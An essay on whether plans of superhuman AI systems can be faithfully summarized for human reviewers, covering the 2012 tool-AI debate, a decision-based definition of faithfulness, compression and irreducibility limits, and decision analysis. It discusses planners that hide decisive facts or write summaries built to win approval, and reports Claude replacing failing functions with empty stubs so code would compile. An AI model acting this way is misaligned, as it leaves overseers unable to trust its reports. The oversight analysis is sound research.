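# Can the plans of superhuman AI systems be faithfully summarized for human review?

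## What would count as a faithful summary of a plan?

People who approve large plans rarely read them in full. A minister who signs off on a dam works from a few pages written by someone who knows the details. AI systems now plan and carry out long pieces of work, and people who worry about the harm such systems could do have often proposed requiring a person to review and approve a plan before anything happens. But if an AI system plans better than any human, that person will mostly see a description of the plan. Their approval is then worth something only if the description leads them to the decision they would have made if they had understood everything. Here, the planner is the AI system that produces the plan, and the reviewer is the person who must approve, reject or change it.

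### The 2012 exchange over "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky gave an early and very plain version of the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. One of his complaints was that the Institute ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. In his scheme, both calculate which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then executes that action, while a tool is instructed to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the best alternatives.

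Karnofsky modeled the tool on Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best one and lets the driver change the settings or ignore the advice. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception, because neither of its instructions gives it anything to gain from the user's reaction.

Karnofsky had written the idea out as pseudocode a year earlier, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and passes the highest-scoring action to a final function called report(). That function would break the action into parts and display predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction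 function had to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn also named the prediction function, not report().

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, wrote in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Karnofsky had not explained how four parts of the program would work, including the reporting step. A chess computer's full reason for a move, for instance, is a search tree of billions of lines of play. In the comments under the post, Karnofsky suggested that a fixed algorithm with no goals of its own could print the plan and answer questions about the plan's effects on particular things. Yudkowsky replied that a question about effects is a question about the effects the asker cares about. A vocabulary for effects therefore fails if it gives the same description to two outcomes that people value very differently.

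He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the system doesn't treat music as valuable, its summary may leave out that loss, or fail to mention that a plan to free up computer storage would overwrite everyone's music. Listing every consequence wouldn't solve the problem, because the list would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

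Karnofsky granted that this was hard but pointed to the record of ordinary software. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map lets him follow the prediction and the reasons for it. Yudkowsky countered with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought the reasons for its predictions were much harder to recover. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for recovering them, and the two never settled the point.

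Karnofsky's Google Maps example seems to support his argument less than he thought. The designers of a route planner know beforehand what drivers care about (time, distance, perhaps tolls), so they can decide in advance what to display. There is no such list for a plan that affects public health, farming and electoral law. For each such plan, a person or program has to work out which consequences the summary should include.

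In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that people who discuss tool AI picture options such as "cure all diseases", but the actual plan would be a list of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands. Nobody can judge such a list by looking at it, so reviewers would depend on the tool's skill at summarizing. Armstrong concluded that this skill is "nearly the entirety of the problem".

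Armstrong tentatively suggested that a good summary is reasonably accurate, leaves out what is irrelevant and is not designed to seduce people into accepting the plan. A hypothetical human outside the universe who watched the future unfold would also agree with it. Armstrong feared that a planner would find plans that exploit whichever criterion its designers chose. He also noted that people cannot find the right criterion by comparing sample summaries and picking the better ones, because they don't know what the samples are summaries of. Practice on toy problems guarantees little about plans that affect the whole human future, and he thought spot-checks were only slightly better than nothing.

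A commenter under his post objected that Karnofsky had in mind a transparent tool, whose reasoning people could inspect. Such a tool would make reviewers less dependent on the summary, but a reviewer who inspected one step in a thousand would still rely on the summary for the other 999.

### Defining faithfulness by the decision

Armstrong's observer outside the universe comes close to a usable definition. Let *p* be a plan and *S(p)* a summary of it, here a static summary, meaning a fixed text that the reviewer reads without being able to ask anything. Write *d(S(p))* for the decision the reviewer makes after reading it: approve, reject or change. Write *d\*(p)* for the decision that the same reviewer, with the same values, would make if they fully understood the plan's consequences. The summary is faithful when

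*d(S(p)) = d\*(p)*

and the failure rate of a way of summarizing, over some population of plans, is how often the two differ:

*F(S) = Pr[ d(S(p)) ≠ d\*(p) ]*

A fact about the plan is decision-relevant if the reviewer's decision would change once they knew and understood it.

A hypothetical case shows how far faithfulness can differ from ordinary accuracy. A regional government asks a planner to raise harvests in a dry valley. The planner returns a scheme of wells, canals and planting dates with twenty significant effects. A detailed summary describes nineteen of them correctly, including figures for grain output, construction costs, jobs and the electricity used by the pumps. It omits the twentieth, which is that the new wells will deplete the groundwater under the neighbouring district, where forty thousand people have no other supply. Their taps will run dry within about twelve years.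 The reviewer approves the scheme after reading the summary, but would have rejected it had they known about the neighbouring district.

Suppose the reviewer had instead read only that harvests will go up a good deal, but that the water comes from under the district next door, which will probably run out of drinking water within a generation and has nowhere else to get it. This vague summary has no figures and covers only two of the twenty effects. The reviewer rejects the plan, as they would have with full understanding. The vague summary correctly describes 10% of the effects, compared with 95% for the detailed one, but it is the only faithful summary if we judge by the reviewer's decision.

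Whether a summary is faithful depends on the circumstances as much as on the text. If the neighbouring district were about to open a pipeline from elsewhere, a fully informed reviewer might approve the scheme, and the detailed summary would become the faithful one with no change to its wording. Faithfulness also depends on which decisions the reviewer can make. The vague summary is enough for a reviewer who can only say yes or no, but one who could ask for different well sites would need to know where the water lies and how fast it is replenished.

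One difficulty with the definition is that the reviewer only chooses between yes and no, so a single word, "approve" or "reject", from a planner that is always right would technically be a faithful summary of any plan. A reviewer who obeyed that word would have a failure rate of zero, but they would have handed over the decision and learned nothing about the plan. To exclude this, we have to require that a summary describe the plan by accurately stating consequences of it, and that the reviewer then decide using their own values.

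A bad summarizer can also have a low failure rate. Suppose a fully informed reviewer would approve 97% of plans and reject the other 3%. A planner that summarizes every plan as having "no serious drawbacks" will fail only 3% of the time, but each failure is a harmful plan that gets approved. The relevant measure here is the probability of approval given that the plan deserved rejection, *Pr[ d(S(p)) = approve | d\*(p) = reject ]*, which is 100%. The severity of each error matters too, since approving one plan that ruins a water supply may do more harm than mistakenly rejecting many good plans.

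Nobody can observe *d\*(p)* when the plan is beyond human understanding, so researchers can measure the failure rate only where they can find the right answer another way, for instance on plans small enough to study in full or old plans whose results are known. The definition doesn't settle how well such measurements generalize to harder plans.

### Existence, comprehension and supply

Whether reviewers get a faithful summary turns on three questions that people often run together.

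Some plans may have no short adequate description. One sentence about drinking water was adequate for the irrigation scheme. But if the harm had been slightly saltier soil in four thousand fields, with a different effect on a different crop in each, there might have been no such sentence.

A faithful summary has to be one that a person can understand, because a statement can be short and true but still useless to the reviewer. If the failure of the wells had depended on a property of the aquifer for which hydrologists have no concept, the reviewer could have read an exact account of it and decided as though it weren't there.

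The system may have calculated that the water table would fall and left this out of the summary, perhaps because nothing in its training taught it that the neighbors mattered, or because its training rewarded summaries that reviewers liked to read.

Once these questions are separated, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky seem to disagree less directly in their 2012 exchange. Karnofsky's claim that the reporting step has no reason to deceive concerns supply, and it addresses only one way supply can fail. The system that overlooks the music collection fails without any motive to deceive. Yudkowsky's point about the chess computer concerns existence and comprehension, and would hold even if the machine were perfectly honest. Google Maps is good evidence that the answer to all three questions can be yes for car journeys.

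The remedy depends on why the summary fails. If no short description of the plan exists, a more honest planner won't help, and reviewers must either refuse the plan or accept it on other grounds. If a short description exists but people lack the concepts to follow it, teaching them those concepts might help. If the planner has the description but leaves it out, reviewers can question the planner or turn to an independent summarizer, which is a person or another AI system that describes the plan.

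### Work too long to read

In 2012 all of this concerned hypothetical machines, but by 2026 programmers were approving work by AI systems that was too long for anyone to read through. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. In May 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had the company's Claude models rewrite it in Rust, which took eleven days. Sumner writes on Bun's website that up to 64 instances of Claude worked on it at once, producing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak.

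The outcome was a pull request (a proposed change that someone must approve before it enters a program) of more than a million lines. "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" Sumner asked. He relied on a test suite with a million assertions, and on other instances of Claude that saw only the changes and were told to find faults in them, rather than on a person reading every line. When something went wrong, he corrected the process that generated the code and left the code itself to Claude. Anthropic reported that the whole existing test suite passed before the merge, and that nineteen regressions (faults in things that used to work) turned up afterwards, all of which have since been fixed. Both accounts come from people at the company that sells the model.

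Something similar to the irrigation case happened when Sumner asked for every part of the new program to compile, meaning that the computer could translate it into runnable form without errors. Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that caused errors with empty stubs, and began adding suspiciously long comments defending its workarounds. "It compiles" would have been a true summary of that work, but a reviewer who approved it on that basis would have approved a program with missing functions. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He had an advantage that most reviewers of plans will lack, because the old program already defined what the new one had to do, whereas a new irrigation scheme has no test suite.

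A good programmer could have understood all of the Bun code, given enough months. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect that the volume of AI output will usually threaten to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who describes having one instance of OpenAI's Astra model read another's output.

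Those are anecdotes, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives figures from one company before and after a "2x" mandate. The company kept pace by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. There is little sign that people became less careful with the changes they did review. After the mandate, changes written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

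Bodkin and colleagues propose requiring the people responsible for a sampled piece of AI research to explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI system, and halting development of that piece if they cannot. This requires more than a faithful summary does, since a reviewer can reach the right decision about an irrigation scheme without being able to explain how the pumps work.

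## Do some plans have consequences that no short description can capture?

One sentence about drinking water could describe the harm in the irrigation scheme, but several writers think no description that a person could read would cover what a much more capable system's plans do. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this from how such a system would find its plans, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues it from the mathematics of data compression. Another argument draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work on processes that nobody can predict without running them.

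### Plans that people could not have found

Yudkowsky made his case in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI systems smarter than people. Items 28 to 30 are about checking a plan before it is carried out. He argues that a system smarter than its operators searches options they never consider, so they cannot foresee what it will propose. The consequences of its proposal also depend on the real world, which is huge and which people know only in part. And if the plan achieves something people could not achieve alone, the system must have used facts they don't know, at the very least the fact that a certain sequence of actions leads to the outcome they want. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out what else the sequence will do.

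Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system. His usual example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that AI systems run on). He thinks people would be unable to check any act powerful enough to work. He writes that an AI system whose actions people can fully understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain".

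Items 28 to 30 are about what people can work out by studying the plan itself. Stuart Armstrong had made much the same point about lists of emails and commands. A good summary may still exist, because someone who would never have thought of drawing water from under the next district can understand, once told, that the district will run dry. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has replied to Yudkowsky that checking a piece of work is often much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky's sentence also concerns *all* the effects of a plan, whereas a faithful summary has to cover only those that matter to the decision.

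Item 36 of the list contains a harder example. Yudkowsky writes that if you showed people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner, they still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they haven't discovered. That seems right, but a town council in 1250 deciding whether to install one would not need to understand the design. "It will cool the hall" describes the benefit, and the councillors could confirm it by standing in front of a machine.

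Now suppose the machine contains a chlorofluorocarbon, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The council has no concept of ozone or ultraviolet light. Someone who understood both could still tell them that if enough towns use these machines, the sun will burn people faster, and more of them will go blind or die of growths on the skin. The councillors would understand every word and could vote on it, but they would have no way to find out whether it was true.

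So unknown physics makes reviewers depend on the planner to supply an honest summary. Yudkowsky might well accept this, since he compares the situation to checking the work of a person as smart as you who is trying to fool you. He also says that nothing in his list is about what is impossible in principle. Items 28 to 30 leave plenty of room for short, faithful summaries from an honest planner, but a dishonest one may never give the reviewer such a summary, even if it exists.

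### Yampolskiy and lossless compression

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI decisions cannot be explained, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or refuse mortgages. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. One that cited only the two most important facts would be readable, but it would leave out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have gone the other way on those two facts alone.

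To show that better explanations wouldn't solve this, Yampolskiy treats explaining as lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can recover the original exactly. The standard measure of how far a string can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no such pattern, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain the record itself and is about as long as the record.

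A counting argument shows how rare the compressible strings are. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Programs are also strings of bits, and the number of programs at least 10 bits shorter than *n* is

*1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1*

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. That is less than 1 in 512 for any n. Yampolskiy encodes each decision, along with the data and model behind it, as a number. No method can compress every such number without loss, so he concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the model itself.

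Later work has made parts of this more precise. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than a model must be wrong about some of the model's outputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a similar minimum length for the complete explanation of an AI system whose outputs follow the true probabilities exactly. But the paper calls this method "naive" because it doesn't show how the length of the explanation relates to how well the system predicts. The theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter explanation for a system that predicts almost perfectly.

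Reviewers can make the right decision without a perfect summary. The counting argument shows that if summaries are short, many different plans must share the same summary. This does no harm if any two plans *p* and *q* that share a summary deserve the same decision, or in the earlier notation, if *d\*(p) = d\*(q)*. Suppose a mortgage applicant's bankruptcy and lack of income put the score 200 points below the approval line, and the other 98 facts can't move it by more than 50 points in total. A loan officer who reads only about the bankruptcy and the income will then reach the right decision. If the other 98 facts could move the score by 300 points, the same short explanation might mislead the officer.

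It is possible to say roughly when a short summary would fail to exist. Suppose that the value of a plan to the reviewer is

*V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

where each *x* is the size of one effect and each *w* is how much the reviewer cares about it. A planner that knew all the weights could do the sum and report only *V*, but that would be no better than the bare word "approve". If reviewers are to apply their own weights, they have to know the effects, or at least those large enough to change the answer. When two or three terms dominate the sum, the summary can be short. When the answer depends on two hundred unrelated effects of about equal importance, it can't be, unless the reviewer lets someone else group them. Many small effects that add up would cause the same trouble.

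Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show which of these cases is typical. It establishes that incompressible strings exist and that most random strings are incompressible, but plans such as irrigation schemes aren't generated at random. There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so although you can prove that a plan has a short description by writing one, no procedure can prove, for every plan that lacks one, that none exists.

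Yampolskiy considers restricting an AI system to decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because the system would no longer be making the best decision, which "may have safety consequences". His argument depends on how much worse the explainable decisions would be, and he doesn't estimate this. A region might accept 3% less grain in return for a scheme it can understand, especially if the planner chooses the best scheme without considering the neighbours' water.

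Yampolskiy also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that a given formal system cannot prove some true statements about the natural numbers. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that this correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. Even if it did, the planner could not have proved the unprovable statement either, so it could hardly have relied on a proof to make the plan.

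### Processes without shortcuts

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, no matter how long that program takes to run. Some strings have a tiny program that would need a thousand years to print them. A reviewer given such a program would have a short, complete and exact description of the outcome, but would still not know what was going to happen.

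Wolfram's term for the underlying problem is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells that hold either 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells take new values at once, and each new value depends only on the old values of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 30 works like this:

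| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. The example starts with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 has the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. After one step the row contains 111. The next three steps give 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and the pattern soon looks random.

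Under rule 128, by contrast, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A block of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step, so a block 1,000 cells wide will be 1,000 − 2*t* cells wide after *t* steps and will vanish after 500. This formula replaces hundreds of rounds of updating. Nobody has found a comparable one for rule 30. Wolfram conjectured that most rules with complicated behaviour have no such formula, so that finding the row after a million steps takes as much work as running them all. There are few proofs, and the best-known case is rule 110, which is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

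Wolfram believed that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this explains why people find complex systems so hard to model. If he is right, a plan that intervenes in an economy or an ecosystem may set off a process that no shorter description can fully capture.

### What coarse-graining keeps and what it loses

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld objected in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this argument assumes someone wants an infinitely precise prediction. Physicists usually want to predict only the large-scale behavior. So Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules, replacing the detailed description with a few large-scale variables that can still be predicted from one another.

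Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaces each block with a single coarse cell. If *A* is the original rule and *P* is the projection, the recipe that turns blocks into coarse cells, they look for a rule *B* such that

*P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))*

for every starting row *x*. In words, running the detailed rule for *N* steps and then zooming out must give the same result as zooming out first and then running the coarse rule for one step. This has to hold exactly. An approximate match doesn't count.

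Rule 146 looks as random as rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which blocks of 1s shrink. Anyone who cares only about structures three or more cells wide can use subtraction to predict how they decay, even though the small-scale pattern still looks random.

They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1.

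The successes vary a lot in how much they preserve. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on one lane, in which each 1 is a car that moves forward when the space in front of it is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of spaces and recorded only how many cars each pair held. The resulting description distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and predicts how they develop. It leaves out which of the two spaces a car occupies, which probably wouldn't matter to a road engineer but would matter to someone waiting for one particular car.

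The result for rule 110, the proven irreducible case, is much weaker. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row, but the rule never produces it. A coarse-graining with blocks of five cells therefore predicts only that no block will contain this pattern after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial. Their other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep nearly all the detail. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce the 64 possible contents of a block only to 63.

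They also separate two kinds of lost detail. In the first, the difference between two starting rows dies out after a few steps, so a description can ignore it without losing anything of lasting importance. In the second, which occurs when rule 146 is reduced to rule 128, a small change to the starting row can affect the detailed pattern at any distance and for any length of time, while the coarse description stays exactly the same. They write that whether such a detail is redundant depends on which aspects of the process one wants to capture. They conclude that the choice of a large-scale description is partly subjective, but that the observer can choose only among the descriptions that work for the system.

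This makes their result less comforting for a reviewer than it sounds. For 240 of the 256 elementary rules, there is some large-scale description whose future can be predicted from the description alone, but nothing guarantees that it covers what the reviewer values. If each isolated 1 in rule 146 were a household, the coarse description would omit them all. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney tried to distinguish informative coarse-grainings from empty ones using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. They found that some valid coarse-grainings score highly.

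Israeli and Goldenfeld's second paper gives a reason to expect simplicity at large scales. The rule for a block of four cells is a table of 16,384 bits, but a short fixed program can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. Large-scale rules therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity for their size. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured, without proof, that this low complexity makes coarse-graining easier. In their experiments with thousands of randomly generated rules, the share they could coarse-grain rose towards 100% as the complexity of the rule fell.

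They suspected that their 16 failures were due only to a lack of computing power. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later searched every projection between elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells, where the earlier systematic search had stopped at four. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for those 16 rules. Their paper leaves open whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

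By their figures, blocks of seven cells allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections, but testing whether one works takes only about two million comparisons. In this toy world, then, a planner could be far better than people at finding a good large-scale description, and people with an ordinary computer could still check it.

Physics offers more encouraging cases. *Prediction* (2010) describes an office that contains roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, each on a chaotic path that nobody can predict beyond a few collisions. The pressure in the office still follows the ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*, which relates it to volume, the amount of gas and temperature. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses the gas law to argue that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. That claim is hard to reconcile with rule 110, whose exact future stays irreducible whichever variables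 one picks. The gas law works because it describes the gas as a whole rather than the position of each molecule, so it helps only people who want to know about the gas as a whole.

### The planner's own limits

When a process has no shortcut, a planner, however intelligent, can learn the outcome only by working through the steps. If it can't do that in time, it can't foresee the outcome and has no knowledge of it to pass on, so review is not the weak point.

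If the planner has enough computing power to run the process, it will know the result, and the result may be very easy to state. Finding out whether the middle cell of rule 30 is 0 or 1 after a million steps could take hundreds of billions of cell updates, but the answer is one digit. Irreducibility therefore limits how quickly anyone can find an outcome, but not how briefly they can report it. The gap between planner and reviewer arises because the planner can run computations that the reviewer can't. A planner might simulate ten thousand versions of the irrigation scheme and discover that the neighbouring district nearly always runs out of water. The reviewer could read that in a sentence, but would need a computer, a model of the aquifer and perhaps several weeks to confirm it.

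The planner may also misjudge how far ahead its own forecasts stay reliable. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines the limits of formal proof with those of long-range forecasting to argue that no algorithmic agent can verify its own maximum prediction horizon in every case. Good estimates are still possible in particular cases, but a planner could honestly promise fifty years of water when its model is reliable for only ten.

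The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast for a particular afternoon is of little use. Forecasting centres therefore use an ensemble, in which they run the same model perhaps fifty times from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the measurements. If a river overflows on Thursday in 12 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 24% chance of a flood, though in practice forecasters also correct for known biases in the model. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate needs that probability, some idea of how deep the water would be, and the time by which she has to decide, but not a description of the fifty simulated storms.

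The example shows that the definition of faithfulness is incomplete. The reviewer's ideal decision, *d\**, was the one they would make if they fully understood the plan's consequences. If that included knowing the future, even a perfect forecast of 24% would count as misleading whenever it led the mayor to a decision she would have changed in hindsight. For unpredictable processes, it seems better to define *d\** by the best forecast anyone could make at the time. A summary is then faithful if it leads the reviewer to the decision they would make if they fully understood that forecast, including its uncertainty.

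Probabilities from a planner would deserve less trust than those from a weather service, though. Forecasters make predictions every day and can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance, but an irrigation scheme happens only once, so its forecast can't be checked this way. The runs in an ensemble also share the errors of the model behind them. If that model omits the connection between the new wells and the neighbours' aquifer, all fifty runs will show the district keeping its water.

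### Models too complex to analyse

Someone has to build the model first, and people may not be able to build a good one for the plans that worry them most. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine this problem for the extreme claim that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model would have to contain before anyone could use it to evaluate an argument for the claim, and they take no position on whether the claim is true.

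They start with a simpler dispute over whether a rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it gets there. A crude model can test Bob's argument, as long as the Moon moves in it. A model that could test the argument about extinction has to meet much stricter requirements. For example, nearly everything in the model's world must be something the AI could modify or take apart, and things like happiness or harm can't be basic ingredients. A model in which the AI just chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" would be uninformative.

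The model should also be simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to work out the AI's near-optimal strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker are simple enough, but the real world and Newtonian simulations of it are not. Each of the other requirements complicates the model, which makes this one harder to meet. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the dynamics behind the risk, whether or not that risk is real, are "invisible to current scientific methods".

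For plans in general, this worry is about predicting what will happen, so it affects the planner as well as the reviewer. A planner with better models might foresee things that people's models can't represent, and reviewers would then have to trust its predictions, as the council did with the ozone layer. But the rocket example also shows that a model can be wrong about almost everything and still be enough to settle the question in dispute. Kovarik and colleagues also point out that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Forecasters, for example, learn what a weather model implies by running it.

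## Do most decisions turn on a few tradeoffs that people can understand?

A company director can approve a new factory without understanding its machinery, provided someone tells her accurately what it will cost, what it will earn and whom it might hurt. People who are hopeful about human review think most superhuman plans could be judged the same way. However strange a plan's workings, they expect it would affect things people already know and care about, and a few of those effects would settle whether to go ahead.

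### A chief executive and her superintelligence

The essay *What Success Might Look Like* imagines a working day for Alice, who runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind. She can't follow the details of what it does. Her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night turning the company's latest work into models and demonstrations. In the morning, Bob takes her through them for a few hours while she asks questions. They settle on some key decisions for her to make, and she thinks about them over lunch.

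The underlying principle is that Alice only needs to know what SuperMind does to "the variables we are familiar with". For example, one of her teams is building a data centre under a mountain range. Its equipment is completely different from a 2025 data centre's but does the same job, so she can still ask how it will affect people and what is left for her to decide. The essay compares her to a shopper who couldn't make the products she uses but can often tell when one doesn't work. When results are harder to judge, the AI has to help people break the problem up differently until they can engage with it.

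Reviewers can also make their own task harder by asking about the wrong level of detail. The essay describes a comedy sketch in which clients order an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The clients have ordinary commercial aims, such as brand loyalty, which they could have discussed sensibly with the expert, but they argue about the lines instead.

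The story assumes that people have already solved several technical and political problems. Nearly all powerful AI systems have learned the same core rules in training, under a human-run international institution, and they want honest feedback. A human officer questions Bob every morning but would never catch an AI that meant to deceive him. AI systems built by another company also check Bob's plans, and they would almost certainly catch any deception. So the variables Alice knows are enough for her only if other safeguards ensure that the figures are reported honestly. The story also claims that a reviewer would need little from an honest planner, and several older lines of research support this.

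### Finding the inputs that matter

Decision analysis developed in the 1960s to help managers and officials choose under uncertainty. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints the 1968 paper in which Ronald Howard set out its procedure. The analyst builds a model that calculates a value from a list of inputs, and sets each input to a middle estimate. The analyst then moves one input at a time from a low to a high estimate, roughly the 10th to the 90th percentile of what experts consider plausible, to see how much the value changes. Inputs that barely affect the value can stay fixed, and the analyst assigns full probability distributions to the rest.

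Suppose the planner behind the irrigation scheme lists twelve uncertain inputs. It expects 50,000 extra tonnes of grain a year at $200 a tonne. Construction will cost $45 million and everything else $35 million. A dollar a year over the life of the scheme is worth about $12 today, so

*net value = 12 × 50,000 × $200 − $45m − $35m = $40m*

Moving each input on its own gives these (invented) results:

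| Input | Expected | Bad case | Good case | Net value, bad case | Net value, good case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harvest (tonnes a year) | 50,000 | 30,000 | 65,000 | −$8m | $76m |
| Price of grain (per tonne) | $200 | $130 | $250 | −$2m | $70m |
| Construction cost | $45m | $90m | $38m | −$5m | $47m |
| Any one of the other nine | | | | $32m or more | $48m or less |

Electricity prices, canal leaks, pump life and six other inputs can each shift the result by at most $8 million. None of them alone can turn the gain into a loss, so a reviewer who cares only about the money could base the decision on the harvest, the grain price and the construction cost.

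Howard also asked how much the decision maker should be willing to pay a clairvoyant to reveal an input's true value. She should pay nothing to learn any one of the nine minor inputs, because she would approve the scheme whatever the clairvoyant told her. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the extra harvest will be only 30,000 tonnes, and that she would approve the scheme without knowing the harvest in advance. Knowing it would save her $8 million one time in ten, so the information is worth $0.8 million. This value is a rough measure of how much a fact matters to the decision.

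Howard warned that testing inputs one at a time is not always enough. The scheme still gains $16 million if the extra harvest is only 40,000 tonnes, and $19 million if grain sells for $165, but it loses $0.8 million if both happen. The nine minor inputs could also matter together. If they vary independently, a combined loss as unlikely as a single bad case would be about √(9 × 8²) = $24 million, and the scheme would still make a gain. But if a recession pushed all nine to their bad cases at once, they would cost $72 million and the scheme would lose $32 million. A faithful summary may then need a sentence about the recession, but the summary would still be short.

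Analysts have applied the method to decisions with much larger consequences. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, describes helping Mexico's Ministry of Public Works choose how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. He scored the options on six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access times. Keeney and Raiffa (2014), in *Airport Development for Mexico City*, call the problem typical but add that one-of-a-kind strategic decisions always have many atypical aspects.

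A chapter in Howard and Matheson's collection follows a hypothetical company, modelled on a real case, that had to decide in 1967 whether to leave, repair or replace its asbestos insulation. The analysis had to account for future regulations, how much fibre 2,000 workers would breathe and scientific uncertainty about how much cancer a given dose causes. But the decision depended on how much the company would pay to spare a worker a one-in-a-million chance of premature death. If it would pay less than $1, it should leave the insulation alone, and if it would pay more than $5, it should replace it. A manager who knew no toxicology could understand that choice and argue about it. The managers in the example chose replacement.

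### How exact the weights need to be

Reviewers may know which tradeoffs matter but not how much weight to give each one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that this is less of a problem than people expect. He compared experts' judgments with linear models, which are weighted sums of several variables. A model is "improper" if its weights are not the best ones for the data, for instance because someone made them all equal.

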